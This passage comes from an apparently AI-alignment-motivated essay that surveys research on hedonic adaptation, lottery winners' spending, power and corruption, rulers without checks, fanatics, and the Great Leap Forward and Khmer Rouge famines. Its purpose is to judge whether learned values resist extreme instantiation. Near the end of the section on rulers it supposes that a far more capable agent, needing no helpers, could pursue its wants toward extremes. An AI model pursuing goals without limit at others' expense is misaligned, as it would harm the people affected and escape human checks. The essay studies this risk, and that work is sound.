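| 2 | 110 | 5 | 115 | 10 |
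| 3 | 110 | 2.5 | 120 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 1.25 | 125 | 10 |
| 20 | 110 | almost 0 | 205 | 10 |

The first person looks for more only when she has less than she aspires to. Her aspiration level rises towards 110 but never passes it, so she has no reason to start looking again. The second person looks for more whenever her satisfaction drops below 10. Her aspiration level rises by 5 each period, so what she has must rise by the same amount, without limit, much as a drug user with tolerance needs a larger dose for the same effect. By period 20 she has more than twice what she started with but is only as satisfied as she was in period 1.

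Both people adapt at the same speed. The first wants the thing itself, and that want can be satisfied. The second isn't obviously greedy, since the feeling she wants is fixed and fairly modest, but her pursuit is endless because she treats that feeling as the goal.

Adaptation can also end a person's effort to recover a loss. If she drops from 100 to 90, her satisfaction goes from −10 to −5 to −2.5 as she adapts. If she can't recover the loss at once, she gradually stops minding it, and her drive to win it back weakens.

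All this assumes that aspirations catch up completely, which the Swedish results contradict. If they catch up with only 60% of any gain, a person who wants a lasting satisfaction of 10 can get it with a single gain of 25, because her aspirations will rise by 15 and stop. Even someone who pursues the feeling itself would then need no further gains. Whether the treadmill is endless therefore depends on how complete adaptation is, and for money it seems incomplete.

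### Other people's incomes

Some researchers have measured aspirations by asking people what income they would consider sufficient. In a 2004 study of Swiss residents, Alois Stutzer found that people with higher incomes named higher sums, and so did people in richer communities. Among people with the same income, those with higher aspirations were less satisfied with their lives. In a 2012 study of rural China, John Knight and Ramani Gunatilaka found a similar pattern. They called it a partial treadmill because income still raised well-being after they controlled for aspirations.

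These surveys were taken at one point in time, so they can't rule out that ambitious people simply earn more. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues tracked adaptation more directly in a 2010 study that followed 7,812 Germans over 17 years. People lost much of the satisfaction from a higher income within four years, but the researchers found no clear sign that they adapted to higher occupational status. The fading effect of income seems to differ from the lasting effect among Swedish lottery winners. Perhaps people get used to a salary more readily than to savings, or the winners' early satisfaction had already faded by the time of the survey.

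Aspirations can also rise across a whole country. In *The increasing cost of happiness*, Morris, Kettlewell and Glozier (2021) found that the income above which extra money adds much less to Australians' happiness rose faster than inflation between 2001 and 2019. People may have come to expect more as those around them got richer, but the necessities that matter most to them, such as housing, may also have risen in price faster than the general index.

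*Income and Well-Being*, a Chinese survey, separates the two kinds of want more clearly. People who earned more than others in their county were happier and more satisfied. Living in a richer county was associated with less negative emotion, but not with more happiness. The paper suggests that hunger and cold hurt no matter what the neighbours have, while enjoying money depends on comparison with others.

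Comparison with others affects what people do as well as how they feel. David Card and colleagues told some employees of the University of California about a website that listed their coworkers' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those who earned more than the median became no more satisfied. In the Netherlands, Peter Kuhn and colleagues studied a lottery that gives prizes to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postcode. People who lived next door to winners, but hadn't bought tickets themselves, spent more on cars than other people without tickets.

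The desire to earn more than others can be endless even if people never get used to what they have. If two neighbours would each be content only when earning 10 more than the other, they can't both be content at once, and every raise that satisfies one gives the other a reason to seek more. If only one of them felt this way, that neighbour would stop seeking raises once 10 ahead.

### Whether fading satisfaction restrains people

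People might strive less if they knew the satisfaction would fade. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared the life satisfaction people expected to have in five years with what they reported then. After events such as marriage, widowhood and unemployment, people's predictions were systematically wrong, partly because they hadn't foreseen how far they would adapt. Someone who expects the next promotion to make her permanently happier will keep working for promotions, and each disappointment can look like a reason to try for a bigger one.

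The formula also assumes that people pursue things because of the satisfaction they feel, but addiction research has found that wanting can continue at full strength while liking shrinks. Where that happens, fading satisfaction wouldn't slow the pursuit.

Adaptation alone doesn't restrain people, because it removes the reward for what they already have, and what they do next depends on whether they mind. The lasting part of the Swedish winners' satisfaction gives more support to the reassuring reading, since it suggests that people can go on judging themselves better off without getting more. Lindqvist and colleagues also report that winners spent their prizes slowly and cut back only modestly on work, which looks more like accepting that the satisfaction fades than chasing it. But nobody offered the winners more prizes for a little extra effort, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they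 would have kept taking them.

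## What people do with sudden wealth and with power

Economists study windfalls mainly to learn whether money makes people stop working. Researchers can use the same records to test whether people want something extreme but can't afford it, because lottery winners only had to buy a ticket to get their money.

### Winners work less and buy ordinary things

In the 1980s the Massachusetts lottery paid its major prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote) compared 237 people who had won these prizes with 259 who had won only a small sum. Winners earned about 11 cents less from work for each extra dollar of prize money they received a year. About ten years into the payments, they had saved about 16% of the prize money received so far.

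The 43 biggest winners had the most freedom to change their lives. They received an average of $160,000 a year in 1986 dollars, about nine times what they had earned in the year before they won. The share who earned anything fell from 70% in that year to 33% six years after the win, compared with a fall from 69% to 57% among people who had won small sums. Few of the third who still earned money can have needed to. The big winners' cars were worth $29,600 on average and their homes $218,100, compared with $16,700 and $174,900 for people with small prizes. But only 42% of winners answered the survey, and the response rate fell as prizes rose, so the survey could easily have missed anyone who did something spectacular with the money.

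Tax records avoid that problem, because winners can't decline to appear in them. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, used Swedish registers to follow players of three lotteries. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5% of average earnings, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners mostly worked shorter hours, about 1.3 fewer a week for each million. They were no more likely to change employer or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have been holding back an ambition to build something.

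American lottery winners cut back on work more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) studied 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000, in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, a household earned about 50 cents less and paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings, which left 60 cents for extra spending. Winners saved most of the windfall for later years. Earnings fell the most among those who already had high incomes, by $3.10 a year for every $100 won, compared with $1.30 among those with the lowest incomes.

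Lottery players choose to gamble, so they may differ from other people. A large American trial avoided this problem by giving money to people who had not bought a ticket. Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients' income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They expressed more interest in starting a business, but were not measurably more likely to start one.

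| Study | People | Earnings given up per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Imbens and colleagues | Massachusetts lottery players | 11 cents |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Swedish lottery players | 4 to 17 cents over a lifetime, depending on age |
| Golosov and colleagues | American lottery winners' households | 50 cents |
| Vivalt and colleagues | Low-income Americans | 16 cents, or 28 for the whole household |

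These figures are only roughly comparable, because the Swedish ones come from a model of after-tax earnings, and Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies underestimated how much people cut back on work. But people in every study worked somewhat less. Someone pursuing a single goal without limit would have little reason to use the money to work less, unless the goal itself required the time.

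Recipients in the trial also spent their money on familiar things. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that measured spending rose by at least $310 a month, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport. Net worth hardly changed, because higher debts offset higher savings. Nearly half of each payment didn't show up in measured spending, net worth or reduced work, and the researchers think most of it was spending the surveys missed.

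All this fits the reassuring reading, but the test is mild. The median winner studied by Golosov and colleagues gained about $44,000, too little to buy anything grotesque. Averages also hide rare behavior. If one in a thousand winners had spent everything on a bizarre project, that would be about 90 people, and the average would barely move.

### Giving it away

Gifts and loans to family or charity rose by 25% in the trial, more than any other kind of spending, but that was only $22 a month. People who received a single lump sum gave more. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes how two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. They knew researchers were following their spending,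 which may have made them more generous.

The most extreme generosity disappeared when more money was at stake. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people promised a share of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. Experiments of this kind usually involve small sums, and the most common choice is to give away the whole prize. When the prize was 1,000 euros, nobody gave it all away, though people still gave about 20% on average. The number who gave exactly half hardly changed with the size of the prize. An extreme choice over five euros is therefore poor evidence of an extreme value.

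### Naming a prize

In 2022 Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno studied how much money people consider enough. They asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their ideal life and choose one of several hypothetical lotteries with equal odds and prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion. In most countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39%.

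Someone who chooses $10 million turns down 99.99% of the money on offer, even though taking the larger prize required nothing more of them and they could have given the surplus away. This is hard to explain unless their wants can be satisfied. However, the question was about an ideal life, so people probably pictured a house and free time. Many might also accept a genie's offer to end malaria, which would cost far more than $10 million, so some of their restraint may come from not having thought of larger uses for money. The minority who want everything on offer matter more than their numbers suggest, because they have the most reason to keep competing after the others stop.

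### Whether the very rich stop

Warren Buffett bought a house in Omaha in 1958 for $31,500 and stayed in it as he became one of the richest people in the world. He ran his company until he was 95. His wish for comfort seems to have been one that could be satisfied, but his wish to build up the company apparently was not. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this combination when they compare a diver's need for air, which can be met, with wants that never end.

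A growing fortune doesn't prove that its owner's desire for money is endless. If $100 billion grows by 5% a year, its owner must spend or give away almost $14 million a day just to keep it from growing. So the fortune of someone who has lost interest in money can grow just like that of someone who always wants more. Using Norwegian tax records, Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found that, excluding gains from rising asset prices, richer households don't save a noticeably larger share of their income. They get richer largely because their assets gain value and they don't sell them.

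Other evidence suggests that many rich people want to hold on to their money. Wojciech Kopczuk found in American estate tax returns that people who died after an illness of months or years left taxable estates about 15–20% smaller than similar people who died suddenly. Those who had been ill could have made arrangements to reduce their estates while healthy, but apparently preferred to keep control of the money for as long as they could. Michael Norton and colleagues asked more than 2,000 millionaires how much money they would need to be perfectly happy. Norton told *The Atlantic* that people at every level of wealth tended to say two or three times as much as they had, so richer people had higher aspiration levels.

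Few very rich people give away most of their money while they live. *Forbes* estimates that only about ten of the 400 richest Americans have given away a fifth or more of their fortunes. More than 200 wealthy people and couples have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reported that the 32 original American signatories who were still billionaires had become 166% richer since 2010, after inflation. That figure leaves out anyone who had given enough to drop below a billion dollars. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, did give most of it away. He donated about $8 billion and spent his old age in a rented flat.

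Most of the others keep accumulating wealth, but it rarely takes over everything else in their lives. They buy yachts and newspapers, found charities and quarrel with their children, and what they do is unusual mainly in its scale.

### Power in the laboratory

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act more readily on their impulses, while a lack of power makes them attend to threats and hold back. If they are right, power reveals what a person already wanted. That could be kind or cruel, so the theory alone doesn't favour either answer to whether learned values resist being pushed to extremes.

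Much of the early evidence came from priming, in which experimenters make people feel powerful for a few minutes. Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some volunteers to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who remembered having power, 33% drew it the right way round for themselves, so that it looked backwards to other people, compared with 12% of the other group. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. In 2016 a project repeated this and nine other psychology experiments at 20 universities and online, and found essentially no effect of power on how people drew the E.

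A 2010 study of "power posing" claimed that holding expansive postures for two minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this on 200 people, the volunteers said they felt more powerful, but the poses did not change their hormones or how much risk they took.

Studies that give people control over real money are more convincing. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues assigned some participants to lead others and let them decide how much everyone was paid. Leaders could choose a split that benefited the whole group, or one that paid them more but left the group with less in total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to choose the selfish split when they had more followers, and when they had more freedom in setting the payments. In the second, with 240 participants, the researchers also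 measured personality and hormones. Honest leaders took less at first, but power still affected them as the game went on. Leaders with both high power and high natural levels of testosterone took the most.

Leaders were chosen at random, so an appetite for power can't explain why leaders with more power behaved worse. This counts against the idea that ordinary values hold steady when people have more options. But the games involved small sums and offered only a few choices, so although people drifted towards taking more, we can't tell how far they would go.

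In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a different pattern in a study where participants drew points from a shared pool. Among those who had just written about an ordinary day, people who cared a lot about being moral and people who cared less each took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about having power, people who cared a lot took about 5.5 and people who cared less took about 7.5. This result would fit Keltner's theory well, but the study used the same kind of writing exercise that failed with the letter E.

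### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits force a powerful person either to leave or to try to get round the rules. Mila Versteeg and colleagues examined 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000, and in 2020 reported that about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time seriously tried to stay. Most tried to amend the constitution. Others replaced it, persuaded judges to reinterpret it, postponed elections or installed a loyal successor. About a third of the attempts failed, usually because of resistance from the public or other politicians rather than from courts.

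A third is too many to call rare. However, wanting another term isn't grotesque in itself. Germany lets a chancellor serve as long as parliament supports her, and Angela Merkel stayed for 16 years. These presidents did wrong by putting their own rule above a limit they had accepted. Some may have been more afraid than ambitious, because a president who has stolen or killed may go to prison after leaving office. Fear can make someone with bounded wants take risks that greed would not, so overstaying doesn't prove an endless desire for power.

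The two-thirds who left don't prove much either. Many had little chance of staying if they had tried, and an ambitious president who expects to fail will leave just as a contented one does. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan measured part of this effect in Brazil, where mayors may serve only two terms in a row. They used government audits of towns chosen by lottery. Mayors who could still run again had misappropriated 27% less money than those in their last term, so part of their honesty came from wanting to be re-elected.

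### Rulers nobody could stop

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, so the timing of their deaths was unrelated to how well they governed. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. A ruler's character seems to affect a country much more when few institutions limit their power.

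In Belgium, Leopold II was a constitutional monarch, and during his reign parliament restricted child labour and gave every man a vote. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where no parliament limited his power. His agents there forced villagers to gather rubber, took hostages and mutilated people. Many historians think millions died, although nobody had taken a census. He spent the profits on palaces, parks and monuments. He never visited the Congo, and the people there probably counted for very little in his decisions. The comparison therefore reflects distance and racism as well as the absence of checks, but it is still the closest thing to an experiment in which one man's values stay the same and his constraints change.

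People with unchecked power have also taken evolved drives much further than usual. Moulay Ismail, sultan of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, had 1,171 children by 1704, according to a French diplomat. Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer simulated this in 2014 and concluded that it was biologically possible if he had sex about once a day for 32 years with a harem of at least 65 women. The women in his household had little say, and his position freed him from the limits that rivals and money place on other men's sex lives.

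The desire for admiration can grow in the same way. Saparmurat Niyazov, the president of Turkmenistan until 2006, renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and put up a gold-plated statue of himself that rotated to face the sun. Most people who enjoy praise would find this absurd, so it is one of the better human examples of extreme instantiation.

Some rulers have chosen to give up power. Diocletian, who had as few formal limits on his power as any Roman emperor, abdicated in 305 and retired to grow vegetables, although illness may have influenced his decision. Nobody has counted how many unchecked rulers were moderate, and moderate rulers attract fewer biographers.

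Leopold wanted money, grandeur and mistresses, and Ismail also built a new capital and fought wars, so neither gave up everything else for one thing. Both pursued several ordinary wants on an enormous scale and gave little weight to other people's lives, much as optimizing a score can sacrifice an attribute the score leaves out. Having several wants kept each ruler's own life from becoming monotonous but did not protect his subjects. Rulers devoted to a doctrine are different because the doctrine can displace their other wants too.

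### Selection, rivals and missing options

People who hold power are not a random sample. Suppose one person in 100 wants power without limit, and such people are 50 times as likely as anyone else to reach high office. For every 50 of them in office there would be 99 others, so they would make up about a third of office-holders, which is roughly the share of presidents who tried to stay. The presidential figures are therefore consistent with either 1% or a third of all people trying to stay if they became president.

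Selection can also make the powerful look better than average. Parties and voters try to reject candidates who seem dangerous, and candidates learn to hide whatever would alarm them. Selection also affects who becomes very rich, since founders who are satisfied with $10 million tend to sell early and never become billionaires. The way the very rich keep accumulating money is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary people would do with a billion dollars. Lottery winners and the leaders in Bendahan's study are better evidence, because they got their money or power by chance. The winners mostly carried on as before, while leaders with more control over others took more at the others' expense. This may be because a winner can satisfy most of her wants without affecting anyone else, but power is control over other people, and using it for oneself usually leaves them worse off.

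Rivals restrain even dictators. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders from their own governments had removed 205 of them. A dictator has to keep generals and ministers content, which leaves less for his own projects and makes it dangerous to pursue plans that would frighten them. Some of his apparent moderation is therefore an effort to keep their support. The worrying reading predicts this, but it doesn't follow that every moderate person is only being prudent. The big lottery winners didn't need to keep such supporters, and they bought slightly better cars when they could have bought much stranger things.

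Everyone so far has needed other people's cooperation. Leopold needed agents to collect the rubber, and Ismail needed soldiers to enforce his orders. Both were limited to plans that they or their advisers could think of and to methods that already existed. Ismail also had only one body and about 20,000 days as sultan. A far more capable agent might need no helpers and could search much more widely for ways to get what it wanted, so even the most powerful people in history are a poor guide to where its wants would lead.

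## Case histories and studies of fanatics and utopian rulers

Unlike Leopold II and Moulay Ismail, a fanatic lets one value override all others, often including his own comfort and survival. This is closer to what the worrying reading predicts, and it shows that learned values don't always keep one another in check. The remaining questions are how people become fanatics, how many do, and what happens when they run a country.

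### Fanatics and committed people

Locke, Hume and Kant described the fanatic as someone who never wavers from an ideal, refuses to examine it critically, and credits it with an authority beyond reason, such as revelation. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas objects that this also describes a Buddhist sage or a tolerant Christian such as Pope Francis. He calls such people true believers. They hold a sacred value, meaning one they won't compromise, doubt or weigh against anything else.

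In his account, a fanatic is a true believer with three further traits. The fanatic needs the value to hold himself together and would lose his sense of who he is without it. He thinks the value is in danger when other people don't share it. He identifies with a group that the value defines. These traits explain his intolerance, since he sees a neighbour's disbelief as a threat to both the value and himself. The Amish also hold strict values, but traditionally they don't mind that outsiders live differently.

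Katsafanas's main example is Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier of the 1870s. After hearing a sermon, Freeman began to receive what he took to be messages from God. He came to believe God was testing him as he had tested Abraham, and he stabbed his sleeping daughter to death. He expected her to rise on the third day. When she didn't, he said that a day in scripture can be any length. Freeman reasoned cleverly to defend a belief he never questioned. But a modern doctor would probably suspect psychosis, so his case is weak evidence of what values do in a healthy mind.

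The abolitionist John Brown is a harder case. He and his sons killed five supporters of slavery in 1856, and three years later he raided a federal armory, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. Katsafanas (2024) explains in *What's so bad about fanaticism?* that Quassim Cassam reserves the word "fanatic" for people with perverted ideals, while Heather Battaly applies it to any passionate obsession, even with a baseball team. Katsafanas thinks the fault lies in a person's psychology and not in the cause. He calls the healthy kind of total commitment devotion, and Nelson Mandela was devoted in this sense.

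Pursuing a value with extreme effort is different from realizing it in an extreme form. A devoted person may make extreme sacrifices for just the outcome that people who admire the value had in mind, such as the end of slavery.

### How one need crowds out the others

Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz (2021) argue in *The Call of the Wild* that a single mechanism, motivational imbalance, produces every kind of extremism, whether admirable or murderous.

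Normally a person's needs limit one another. A hungry student who also wants to stay slim, for example, will pass over some foods. When one need grows much stronger, perhaps because something has frustrated it or a chance to satisfy it has appeared, it pushes the others out of mind. Actions that the other needs had ruled out then become acceptable, so the person has more ways to satisfy the dominant need, including harmful ones.

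*Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* (Kruglanski, 2018) describes experiments on these last two steps. Students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight listed what they might have for lunch. When the experimenters strengthened their commitment to enjoying food, the students listed more foods, and the added foods were tastier and more fattening. A further experiment found that students added fattening foods because their dieting goal had weakened. One of the experiments used priming, the technique that failed in the study of letters drawn on foreheads, and findings about planning lunch may not apply to planning a murder.

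Similarly, flies tolerate more bitter contaminants in their food as they get hungrier. In animals the imbalance usually ends once they have met the need, but people can sustain it for years because stories and friends reinforce it. Kruglanski thinks the dominant need in violent extremists is significance, the desire to matter and be respected. They hear a story in which violence earns significance, and the people they trust confirm the story and admire those who act on it.

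If Kruglanski's theory is right, it weakens the reassuring view that learned values resist being pushed to extremes, because a person can have many partial checks that stop working when one want becomes strong enough. However, Kruglanski can find a dominant need behind almost any extreme act after the event. He treats revenge, payments to a bomber's family and the hope of paradise all as routes to significance, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his theory.

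### People who refuse to trade

Researchers can test whether people hold a value absolutely by offering them more to compromise it. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports such a test with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises. Moral absolutists, who also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify compromise, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

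Each person responded to a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. The researchers randomly added a material benefit to some deals, such as $1,000 a year for ten years to every Palestinian family, or $1 billion a year for a century from the United States to Israel. Other deals included a symbolic concession by the enemy, such as Israel formally giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

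The material benefits made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, but they made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against it. With symbolic concessions, the odds that absolutist settlers strongly supported a violent response fell by three-quarters, and the odds that absolutist refugees felt joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half.

The absolutists cared a great deal about the enemy's symbolic gestures, which didn't change how much land they got. Someone who only wanted as much holy land as possible should not have cared, so the absolutists seem to have been following a rule about what may decently be exchanged for what, instead of maximizing a quantity. But the deals were imaginary. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* also gives a more hopeful picture of what people would accept, though it covers whole populations and not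 absolutists. Representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo, and the most popular deals offered practical benefits such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases.

*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) examines willingness to die among people fighting Islamic State in northern Iraq. In early 2016 the researchers questioned 56 fighters at the front line, including Kurdish Peshmerga, Kurds in the Iraqi army and Sunni Arab militiamen. More than half had been wounded in battle. The researchers asked them to choose between values they held sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan, and groups they felt inseparable from. Of these fighters, 59% put at least one value above their family, and they said they would make greater sacrifices than the others did. When 545 people in Spain were given a similar choice,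 over 77% chose the group they felt closest to, which for most was their family.

People who put family first may have stayed away from the front, so the gap doesn't show that war changes what people value. The fighters' answers were also less extreme than their situation, with the three groups averaging between 1.7 and 2.6 on a 0-to-5 scale of willingness to make costly sacrifices. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* found that, among prisoners, only the jihadists were willing to sacrifice more for their value than for their group.

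### The Great Leap Forward

Rulers can impose their values on people who don't share them. In 1958 Mao Zedong and the Chinese Communist Party began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize a poor farming country and make it fully communist within a few years. They measured progress mainly in tonnes of steel and grain. Officials merged farms into communes of about 5,000 households, replaced family kitchens with canteens, and sent up to 90 million people to make steel, many of them at backyard furnaces. About 3 million of that year's 11 million tonnes of steel were useless, and crops rotted because so many farmers were away.

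Officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but later revised the figure to 200 million. Modest exaggeration at each level of administration could produce a gap that large. If village, commune, county, prefecture and province each add 13% to the figure they receive, 200 million becomes nearly 370 million. Believing it had a surplus, the government reduced the area sown with grain, collected about 40% of the much smaller harvest of 1959, and exported over 4 million tonnes.

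The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that during China's Great Famine, and only then, rural death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person. They blame a rule that set each area's grain quota from its expected harvest, took a larger share from productive areas, and couldn't adjust when the harvest failed. Suppose people need 200 kg of grain a year, the state plans to leave everyone 220 kg, and every harvest comes in 20% below expectations. An area expected to grow 300 kg per person grows 240 kg, hands over its quota of 80 kg, and keeps 160 kg. An area expected to grow 250 kg per person grows 200 kg, hands over 30 kg, and keeps 170 kg.

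| Grain per person | Productive district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota | 180 kg | 30 kg |
| Actual harvest | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| Left to eat | 140 kg | 170 kg |

The productive district grew far more food than it needed, yet its people went hungrier. The economists conclude that the rule accounts for an important part of the deaths.

Estimates of the death toll range from about 16 million to 45 million. The low figures rely on official statistics. In 1984 the demographers Basil Ashton and colleagues corrected for unregistered deaths and reached 30 million. Cao Shuji used local histories and reached 32.5 million, and Frank Dikötter used party archives to argue for at least 45 million. Estimates also depend on how many people would have died anyway. In a population of 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate from 10 to 15 per thousand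 a year lowers the estimate by 13 million over four years. Cormac Ó Gráda has criticised Dikötter for assuming a rate as low as 10.

The Great Leap Forward sacrificed food, family life and honest record-keeping, but Mao was pursuing several goals at once. He wanted communism, national strength, a faster revolution than the Soviet Union's, and his own authority. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and purged others as "rightists". A ruler who cared only about the harvest would have welcomed an accurate report of it. The leadership's other concerns had survived, and from late 1960 it closed canteens, let families farm small plots again and imported grain, though most of the victims had died by then.

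The behaviour of provincial officials suggests that ambition caused much of the damage. In a 2011 study, James Kung and Shuo Chen compared provinces by their leader's rank. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee could still hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater privileges. Full members had less to gain because promotion to the Politburo was very hard to achieve. Provinces under alternate members took about 3 percentage points more of the harvest in excessive procurement, and their excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher. Kung and Chen estimate that rank alone explains about 17% of excess deaths. Dali Yang and colleagues later disputed this account and gave more weight to political loyalty.

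Mao's beliefs still set the direction, since careerists would have competed over something else if he had rewarded something else. But most of the people who carried out his policy didn't need to be fanatics. Their superiors judged them by how much grain they reported, and hunger in their villages didn't lower their rating.

### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took Cambodia in April 1975, wanted to build a self-reliant communist society faster than anyone had before. Within days they marched about two million people out of the capital. They abolished money, markets, most schooling, religion and, eventually, family meals. They used rice production as their proxy for success. Their 1976 plan set a national target of three tonnes per hectare, up from about one before the war, and the leaders meant to export the surplus to pay for machinery.

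Local officials who missed the rice target might be killed if they admitted it, so many sent rice that their villagers needed to eat. The leaders blamed the shortages on sabotage and looked for traitors. At Tuol Sleng, a former school in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured prisoners into naming accomplices, and guards killed at least 12,000 people, many of them party members.

Nobody knows how many Cambodians were alive when the Khmer Rouge won in 1975, because the country had held no full census since 1962 and a civil war had killed or displaced many people. The historian Michael Vickery, who assumed a smaller starting population, estimated about 740,000 excess deaths under the regime. Ben Kiernan combined population figures with survivors' accounts of their families and estimated about 1.7 million, roughly a fifth of the population. In 2015 the demographer Patrick Heuveline varied all the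 uncertain assumptions together and found that 1.2 to 2.8 million deaths were plausible. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge claimed more than 3 million, a figure most scholars reject.

The Khmer Rouge's conduct fits the pursuit of purity better than the pursuit of rice, because a movement can always find someone less pure than the rest. They can't have been maximizing rice production, since they starved their workers and killed many educated people, including engineers. They also persecuted the Cham and Vietnamese minorities. But purity wasn't the leaders' only goal. They also wanted territory, independence and their own survival, and they accepted Chinese aid while preaching self-reliance.

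Cambodia is stronger evidence than China for the worrying reading, that learned values don't resist being pushed to extremes. The Chinese leadership partly corrected itself, while the Khmer Rouge went on killing until Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978. But neither case looks like leaders maximizing a single value. In both, they gave a few aims far too much weight, punished anyone who reported the harm, and ruled through officials who were afraid or ambitious.

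### How many fanatics there are, and how they leave

Ginges and Atran write that sacred causes usually move only a small part of a population to violence. By 2018 the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London had counted about 41,000 foreigners, including women and children, who had joined Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. That is about one in 44,000 of the world's roughly 1.8 billion Muslims. Many more may have sympathised but been unable to travel, and not everyone who went was a fanatic.

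This is far below the share of absolutists among the settlers and Palestinians. Evidently many people call a value non-negotiable but few let it suppress everything else. The number who do depends on circumstances. Kruglanski notes that in wartime most of a society may mobilise and fight.

Most extremists eventually stop. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, in *To the Fringe and Back*, report that members of militant far-right groups stay for about ten years on average. In their theory, people return to moderation when the dominant need weakens, when other needs grow stronger (after marriage, for instance), or when they realise that extremism isn't giving them what they wanted. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues studied 87 autobiographical accounts by people involved in terrorism. Disillusionment with aspects of the group, such as its strategy or members, explained more departures than the attractions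 of ordinary life did. Many of those who left kept their beliefs.

Peaceful movements lose people too. In the 1980s the sociologist Eileen Barker found that about nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain never joined, and that most who joined left within about two years.

Members who take ten years to leave a movement in power leave too late to protect anyone from it. If a tenth left each year, about 70% would remain after three and a half years, roughly as long as the Khmer Rouge ruled. Leaving was also nearly impossible in Cambodia, where doubters risked execution.

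Fanatics also don't have to be numerous. The Khmer Rouge won with roughly 70,000 soldiers, less than 1% of a country of nearly eight million. Once a small group controls appointments, it can fill the other posts with people who comply. If half of officials would refuse an order that starves their district, and the leaders replace every refuser with someone picked at random from the same pool, refusers would hold a quarter of the posts after one round and about 3% after four. The state would then act as though nearly everyone agreed with the leaders, even though the population's values hadn't changed.

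### Isaiah Berlin's argument about final harmony

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought such regimes were so ruthless because of an old assumption, which he describes in his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. It holds that every real question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. If so, a perfect society is possible in which nothing of value has to be given up for anything else. Someone who believes this and thinks he knows how to get there will conclude that any sacrifice is justified to make humanity happy for ever, and that anyone who resists is ignorant or wicked. People are then killed for the sake of this future, which is repeatedly put off.

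Berlin argues that real values conflict. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with a decent life for the weak, and justice can be incompatible with mercy. He concludes that a perfect harmony of values is incoherent as well as out of reach, and that people have to make trade-offs and keep them humane.

The reasoning he attacks is like that of the reckless agent with unlimited wants. Decision theorists use the word "fanaticism" for a related view, that a tiny chance of a vast enough good outweighs any certain good. A leader has a reason to stop as the deaths increase if he thinks the perfect society would be very good but not infinitely good, or if he doubts that his plan will achieve it.

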